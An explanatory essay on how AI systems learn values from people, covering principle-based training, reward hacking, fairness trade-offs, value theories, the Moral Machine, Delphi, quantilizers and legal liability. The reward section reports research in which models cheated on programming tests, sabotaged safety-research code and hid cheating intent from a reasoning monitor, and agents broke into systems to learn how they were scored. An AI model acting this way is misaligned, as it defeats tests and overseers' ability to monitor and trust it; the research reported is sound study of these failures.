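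Outsiders can read and criticise written principles, which is hard to do with the preferences of 40 contractors. A company can also add a principle against flattery without hiring new raters. But a model still has to apply that principle, and it can recognise that an answer flatters a mistaken user only if it can identify the mistake. The model also learned words such as "harmful" and "respectful" from human text, so its judgements may bring back some of the habits that the principles were meant to remove. They may also introduce new biases, such as the preference for machine-written descriptions that Laurito and colleagues found.

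Principles also conflict and leave gaps. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between values supported by companies' published specifications, and tested 12 leading models on them. In over 70,000 cases, the models' answers differed substantially. OpenAI's models broke the company's own specification much more often on the requests that produced the most disagreement. When a specification supports two answers, something else determines the model's choice, possibly the ratings, the original training text or chance.

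### Conduct that nobody demonstrated

An automatic check doesn't depend on raters' tastes. If a program passes its tests, the model earns a reward whether or not anyone likes the code. But the model may find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. Sisask and colleagues found a similar problem in their self-play cars. The stop line at a traffic light covered only the lane that entered the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others occurred because the simulators differed in what counted as running a red light.

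No driver had shown the cars this trick. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and repeats those that score well, so an accident early in training can become a habit. Penalising departures from human behaviour makes such discoveries rarer, but they still become the dominant behaviour if the reward is large enough compared with β.

Training on a faulty reward can also affect behaviour outside the training tasks. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on a safety research project's code, it tried to sabotage it in 12% of cases. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable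 in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the model continued to cheat. The researchers had supplied the tricks, so the experiment does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

Penalising the signs of cheating may only hide it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) monitored a model's written reasoning, where it often wrote that it intended to cheat. When they penalised such statements heavily during training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. In August 2026 METR, which tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

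Imitation and reward therefore need different tests. Testers can check the demonstrations for faults the system may have copied. To find faults introduced by a reward, they have to search for high scores earned in unexpected ways and compare the corrected policy with the copy it started from.

### Fairness targets that exclude each other

For some kinds of social bias, the goal of a correction is clear. If a model is given 100 pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name, and it invites 50 applicants with white-sounding names to interview but only 40 with Black-sounding names, a developer can penalise the difference within each pair until it disappears. In real records, however, the groups differ in more than their names, so "treat them equally" can have several meanings.

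In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova studied tools that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups, which can be true even if ProPublica's claim is also true.

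Suppose a tool flags people as high-risk in two groups, and 50% of one group and 20% of the other are arrested again. In both groups, 80% of the people it flags are arrested again (its precision), and it fails to flag 20% of those who are arrested again (its miss rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
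| Not arrested again | 50 | 80 |
| False-positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share. In general, if p is the share of a group who are arrested again (its base rate),

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

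If a tool has the same precision and miss rate in two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates must differ, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody. More data or a better training method cannot remove this conflict as long as the tool makes mistakes.

A developer could add a penalty that forces group A's false-positive rate down to 5%, so that the tool flags only 2.5 harmless people per 100 group members. If precision stayed at 80%, the tool would correctly flag only 10 people and miss 40 of the 50 who are arrested again, raising the miss rate from 20% to 80%. If the miss rate stayed at 20%, precision would have to rise to 94%, and a flagged person in group A would be more likely to be arrested again than one in group B. Flagging the same share of both groups, another common definition of fairness, would require further changes, since the tool now flags 50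 people in group A and 20 in group B.

The base rates may also be wrong. Arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol, so the difference between 50% and 20% may exaggerate a difference in behaviour or suggest one that doesn't exist. If so, better records could reduce the conflict, but a fairness penalty calculated from the old records would not correct the error.

Which rate to equalise depends on what happens to the people the tool selects. If a flag keeps someone in jail, a false positive takes away an innocent person's freedom. If it brings an offer of help, a miss may matter more. In recruitment, the tool selects people for interviews, so a miss is a good applicant it rejects. Equal miss rates would give good applicants in both groups the same chance of an interview, while a false positive mainly wastes an hour of the employer's time.

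## Who decides what is worth copying, and on what grounds

Most drivers roll through stop signs, so a company that treats rolling as a fault cannot have taken that standard from its recordings of drivers. It needs other grounds for the standard, and someone must have the right to choose them.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, use a bad argument to illustrate the problem: few people tell the truth, so it is ethical not to tell the truth. The argument fails because purely factual premises about how people behave cannot support a conclusion about what is ethical. Philosophers call this mistake deriving an "ought" from an "is", or the naturalistic fallacy.

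If we add the premise that machines ought to have our values, we can validly infer what machines should value from what people value. But Kim and colleagues reject that premise, because most people cheat a little and a machine that copied them would do harm. People do not even want to adopt all the values they see in others. A developer can build a machine that is always honest or one that is only as honest as the average person, but cannot learn which is better by observing people.

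Using cleaner data does not avoid the problem, because whoever selects the examples is already applying an ethical standard. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because those pedestrians were considerate, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. Kim and colleagues consider selecting examples in this way reasonable as long as the trainers state and defend their standard. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) reports that professional ethicists' judgements are as open to bias and irrelevant influences as other people's, so handing the choice to experts does not solve the problem either.

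The 2021 paper proposes testing the reasons for an action. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, the shop would lock its watches up and she could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test. An ambulance driver who used the siren on every trip would also fail if other drivers would learn to ignore sirens as a result. A survey could establish whether drivers would do so.

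Observing people is therefore still useful. In some places, drivers expect others to push in from a side street without waiting for a gap, and they make room. Elsewhere the same move is dangerous because nobody expects it. A self-driving car needs data on the local habit to predict what other drivers will do, but the habit alone does not make pushing in right.

The test gives different answers for the rolling stop depending on the driver's reasons. A driver fails if she rolls through because she is in a hurry and trusts others to stop, since she could not trust them if they all did the same. She may pass if she rolls through because she can see that the crossroads is empty, since it would stay empty even if everyone followed her example. A cloned policy has no stated reasons to test. Kim and colleagues accept this and conclude that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist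 of explicit rules, perhaps ones that approximate what a network has learned.

The paper's principles are also open to dispute. One of them forbids an action if the person taking it must believe it will interfere with someone else's legitimate plans. When a pedestrian runs out and another car is following closely, the paper concludes that the driver should brake, because braking might not cause a crash, whereas failing to brake would certainly hurt the pedestrian. Most people would agree about braking, but this reasoning gives the same answer whether a rear-end crash is unlikely or almost certain. The paper explicitly does not try to defend its principles. The gap between "is" and "ought" means that someone has to supply a moral premise, but it doesn't determine which premise they should choose.

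### Gabriel's six standards

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares six things a machine could be designed to follow. The table applies them to a car whose owner habitually speeds and a hiring tool whose user is biased against a group.

| Standard | The speeding driver's car | The biased recruiter's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Drives at the speed she sets | Applies her criteria literally |
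| Expressed intentions | Drives as fast as she means it to | Works out what she means by "a good fit", prejudice included |
| Revealed preferences | Speeds as she does | Rejects the group as often as she does |
| Informed preferences | Slows down if she has underestimated the danger | Stops discriminating if she held a false belief, but not if she dislikes the group |
| Interests | Slows down where speeding endangers her | Finds her good staff, and discriminates only if that benefits her |
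| Values | Keeps to the speed that the chosen morality allows | Treats applicants as the chosen morality requires |

Instructions fail when people ask for the wrong thing, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. If a recruiter's ten best engineers are all men and she asks a machine to find more people like them, it may select only men. A machine that correctly inferred her intention would avoid that mistake, but it would also carry out a harmful intention more effectively.

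Gabriel gives several reasons not to treat revealed preferences, the ones people show in their behaviour, as an authority. People choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People also adapt their preferences to what they expect to get. If women seldom apply for senior posts because they expect rejection, a tool that treats their applications as their preferences will show them junior posts. Everyday choices also reveal little about what people would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

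Better information removes some of these problems, but a well-informed person can still be malicious. A person's interests are a safer guide, since people broadly agree that health, security and education are good for them. But the driver's interest in her own safety does little to protect pedestrians, and a thief can benefit from stealing. A machine meant to serve everyone's interests needs a rule for weighing the time the driver saves against the risk to pedestrians.

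Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning what the machine morally ought to do "as defined by the individual or society". The choice between the individual and society matters a great deal. A recruiter who sincerely believes that women should not be engineers would be following her own values, but not those that most countries have written into law.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that this definition is too vague to use, and suggests defining values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A developer could ask recruiters which criteria they used in a choice they were proud of. Such criteria are easier to collect, but some people value loyalty to their own group for its own sake, so someone still has to decide which criteria to accept.

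Gabriel proposes looking for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory could not persuade everyone of it, so building it into machines would impose it on those who disagreed. One option is to start from principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. These clearly count against discrimination in hiring but are little help in setting a speed. Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found agreement on ideas such as fairness and privacy but large differences in what people meant by them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

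Another option is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who might be the driver, her passenger or a child on the pavement would probably not give up much of the child's safety to save a few seconds. Someone who might be any of the applicants would not want a tool that marked people down for their names. The experiment is less helpful when the competing harms are closer in size, such as in deciding whether a car should wait behind a cyclist for one minute or five.

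### What people would want if they were better

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to avoid having programmers choose moral principles for a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people. His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him.

Yudkowsky proposes that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also consider how people would have developed together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

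The part about who we wish we were goes beyond informed preferences. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as something Fred really wants. A recruiter who would be ashamed of her dislike for a group is similar. A tool that followed her informed preferences would still discriminate for her, while one that followed her extrapolated wishes would not.

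Other people would have to outweigh a recruiter who is proud of her prejudice. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a weak, confused one held by 60%, so it is not a simple majority vote. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Programmers would get no more say than anyone else. He hoped the procedure would expose practices that seem normal now but that later generations will condemn, as people now condemn slavery.

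No one knows how to do this calculation, and people's wishes may not converge however much they learn. A company could also abuse the idea by claiming to know what its customers would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky warns against people doing this to each other. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. For a car, a modest use of the idea is probably sensible. If nearly every driver would slow down on learning that a hedge hid pedestrians, the car can slow down without guessing what a perfected driver would want.

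### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think it far from clear how to put either Gabriel's standard or Yudkowsky's into practice. They make the narrower proposal that a machine should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards.

Standards based on a person's role suit both running examples. Britain already requires self-driving cars to match a careful and competent driver, regardless of how the average person drives. A recruiter's role is to find people who can do the job, so her dislike of a group is irrelevant even if it is her strongest preference. Developers can write such standards without settling what a good life is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that much training already works this way. Raters usually judge how well an answer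 follows the instructions, which is a standard for assistants, rather than saying what they want from life in general.

But a role can itself be unjust. American newspapers once printed separate job advertisements for men and women, and a recruiter who used them was doing her job as most people then understood it. Requiring all stakeholders to agree is meant to prevent this, since women looking for work would have had to agree too. But the protection depends on who counts as a stakeholder, and someone has to decide that. A role also covers only the situations its creators considered. The standard for a careful driver developed for people who each drive one car, so it does not settle how a fleet should coordinate.

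### The Moral Machine

One way to begin agreeing on standards is to ask very large numbers of people. Edmond Awad and colleagues did this with the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. The results, published in Nature in 2018, covered almost 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

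Awad and colleagues grouped countries by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in a mainly Asian and Middle Eastern group. A group made up largely of Latin American countries, with France and some places under French influence, more strongly favoured women and fit people. People in countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally. This last result is a reason to be wary of building local opinion into cars, because the cars would discriminate more by wealth in more unequal countries.

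The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men, so the totals do not represent any country's population. Better sampling could fix this, but it would not answer the objection that a vote does not justify a choice. Kim and colleagues point out that in 1838 a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Leaving race out of the questionnaire does not solve the problem, because it hides a prejudice that may exist, which makes the results a less accurate picture of the culture, and leaves other prejudices unexamined. In 2017 a German government ethics commission had already said that cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age or sex, which rules out the Moral Machine's most popular kind of distinction between people.

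Turning votes into a decision also requires choosing how to combine them. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data to predict how individual voters would rank the options in a new dilemma, and then combined the rankings. Kim and colleagues describe the method of combining them as a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in every ranking.

Suppose 100 residents rank three speeds for automated cars on their street. Sixty prefer 40 km/h, then 30, then 20. The other 40 prefer 30, then 20, then 40. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so 40 km/h gets 120 points, 30 km/h gets 140 and 20 km/h gets 40. It therefore selects 30 km/h, whereas a majority vote would select 40. Both methods are democratic, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds. Neither method gives a vote to pedestrians who only pass through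 the street.

The dilemmas are also a poor guide to driving. A car can rarely determine that it must kill one of two people, or how old they are. It constantly has to choose its speed and how much room to leave, and choosing these well prevents most such dilemmas.

### Delphi

Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements by Americans about everyday situations described in words. It learned, for instance, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi in 2021 and published a later version of the work in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

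In the first version of the paper, human judges accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 52.3% with no examples. The comparison shows that a model needs more than training on general text to answer such questions well. But the 92.1% measures agreement with the judges rather than moral correctness, so if the judges share a prejudice, a model that copies it scores higher.

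Users quickly found bad answers once Delphi was opened to the public. It rated committing genocide as acceptable if that made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. The first failure seems to come from a misleading cue, because phrases such as "makes everybody happy" usually accompany harmless acts. The second seems more like a copied prejudice, though the answer alone does not show whether it came from the moral judgements or from the web text used in earlier training. The researchers corrected some of these answers and acknowledged that Delphi was biased and had limited knowledge of other cultures. They had intended it to describe people's judgements, not to give advice, but a website that answers moral questions with "it's wrong" encourages users to treat it as an authority.

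The 2025 paper explores combining learned judgements with explicit moral constraints. That would help the model judge genocide, which almost any list of constraints would cover. In ordinary disputes, such as whether a driver may roll over the line at 3 a.m., its answers would still depend on what its American judges tended to say.

### Copying people as a safety limit

Another practical argument for copying ordinary people is that their faults are familiar, and laws, insurance and other people's caution have developed in response to them. A car that drives like a mediocre driver will do some harm, but only in ways people have seen before. A system that searches for the highest score may instead find something that no person would try.

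In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to keep some of this protection while improving on people. Her "quantilizer" ranks the actions a person might take by how well they are expected to turn out, and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to how often people take each one. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among people, so

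expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from copying people.

This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of.

The faulty reward described earlier ranks swerving around the stop line first, a full stop second and a roll last, so a car that maximised it would always swerve. If 90% of drivers roll, one in a million swerves and the rest stop, a quantilizer with q set to 10% stops almost every time and swerves once in 100,000 approaches.

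The protection weakens as the fault becomes more common. If only 1% of drivers stopped, the best tenth of their behaviour would still consist mostly of rolling. The designer would have to reduce q to 1%, which would allow rare disasters to become 100 times as likely instead of ten times. The limit also has to apply to whole plans. If a car makes ten decisions in a row and picks each from the best tenth, a dangerous sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among people, so the limit would offer no protection.

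Even a small probability matters in a large fleet. At a million approaches a day, one swerve per 100,000 means ten swerves a day. Copying can also do harm at scale when no single decision is unusual. Suppose each of ten employers independently invites 50% of one group of applicants and 40% of another. Someone who applies to all ten has a 0.1% chance of getting no invitation if she is in the first group and a 0.6% chance if she is in the second. If all ten employers use one tool that copied those rates and always gives the same applicant the same answer, those chances rise to 50% and 60%. The tool favours the first group no more than the recruiters did, but an applicant it rejects is now rejected by all ten employers.

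Imitation also offers the least protection in new situations. People have not demonstrated what a car should do when it and 1,000 others nearby lose their network connections at once. The argument's baseline also includes existing harm. In a society that excludes some people from good jobs, a system that stays close to normal conduct will continue to exclude them without doing anything that looks extreme.

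Christiano suggests a different reason not to rely on imitation for long. He thinks the problem with scaling it up is that it may stop working well enough, rather than that it becomes dangerous, and that developers would then replace it or add other methods. Makers of language models have since added a great deal of reward-based training. If the limit comes from staying close to people, it weakens as developers pursue abilities that people do not have.

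### Who should have the authority

Developers currently make most of these decisions, because they choose the data, write the graders' instructions and decide when a product is ready. They know most about what the system can do, but they also profit from selling it. Their technical methods may also favour some moral views. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a total, is easier to fit with theories that add up benefits than with theories of rights, which forbid some actions whatever the total. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) concludes that people need to choose principles collectively to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest.

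Companies could instead let customers choose, which is the reply *Good robots must not be made to learn from bad human habits* imagines from Musk. This works badly when other people bear part of the risk, as with Tesla's speed settings in Europe. The column raises the same worry about finance, where an automated trader might learn from people who bend the rules for profit. Customers would have little reason to choose an honest automated trader if other people bore the losses.

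Clatterbuck and colleagues compare AI systems with people who act for others. A personal assistant mostly works as the client wishes, while a lawyer also has to follow professional rules the client cannot waive. A self-driving car on a public road should be more like the lawyer, with safety rules its owner cannot waive.

Regulators can set such limits with a public mandate and enforce them against every company. But they act slowly and often cannot tell what a neural network has learned. They can partly avoid the second problem by regulating what the car does. A rule that cars must stop fully applies whether a car learned to make rolling stops or was programmed to.

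Affected people who are neither customers nor voters can still take part directly. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a food charity in Pittsburgh to design a program that recommends where to send donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that received the food each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the program combined the models' rankings with a Borda count. Participants also said how much weight each group should have. Unlike most visitors to the Moral Machine, they knew the problem and would live with the results. This approach takes a lot of effort and suits a local service better than a language model with users in every country. For hiring tools, a company could at least involve rejected applicants as well as recruiters.

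### Who answers for the harm

When a car injures someone while repeating a habit it copied, many people have contributed a little. Thousands of drivers demonstrated the habit without knowing what a car would learn from the recordings. A labeller approved the clips, an engineer trained the network, and the owner may have been supervising. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn of "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system did.

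When Kim and colleagues apply their tests to an automated vehicle, they treat the designer of its software as the driver. That seems right for a copied habit, at least if "designer" means the company rather than one engineer. Unlike the drivers in the recordings, the company chose whom to copy and could have tested for the habit, and only it can remove the habit from every car.

The company also should not be able to excuse itself by showing that most people do the same. American courts settled a similar question in 1932 in the T. J. Hooper case, named after a tug that lost its barge in a storm. The owner had not equipped the tug with a working radio, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

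Legal responsibility still depends on how much the human is supposed to do. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a company must take responsibility for how an approved self-driving car drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. With a supervised system such as Tesla's, the driver remains responsible, but the manufacturer can share the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury assigned a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for his phone with Autopilot engaged. The case concerned Autopilot's design and marketing, not a habit it had copied.

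Minor violations can escape enforcement more easily than crashes. Police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver. Under a California law, police can instead send the manufacturer a notice of the violation, starting in July 2026. A notice is a weaker penalty than a fine, but it may be more useful against a copied habit because it reaches someone who can change the software.

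Employers usually cannot escape liability for discriminatory hiring by blaming their software. The law is less settled on whether the software's maker is also liable. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She did not decide whether the tools had discriminated.

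Someone harmed by a model's habit will often be unable to prove that it came from the training data, because the company holds the data, the graders' instructions and the earlier versions of the model. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses this by requiring courts to presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence it has been ordered to produce.
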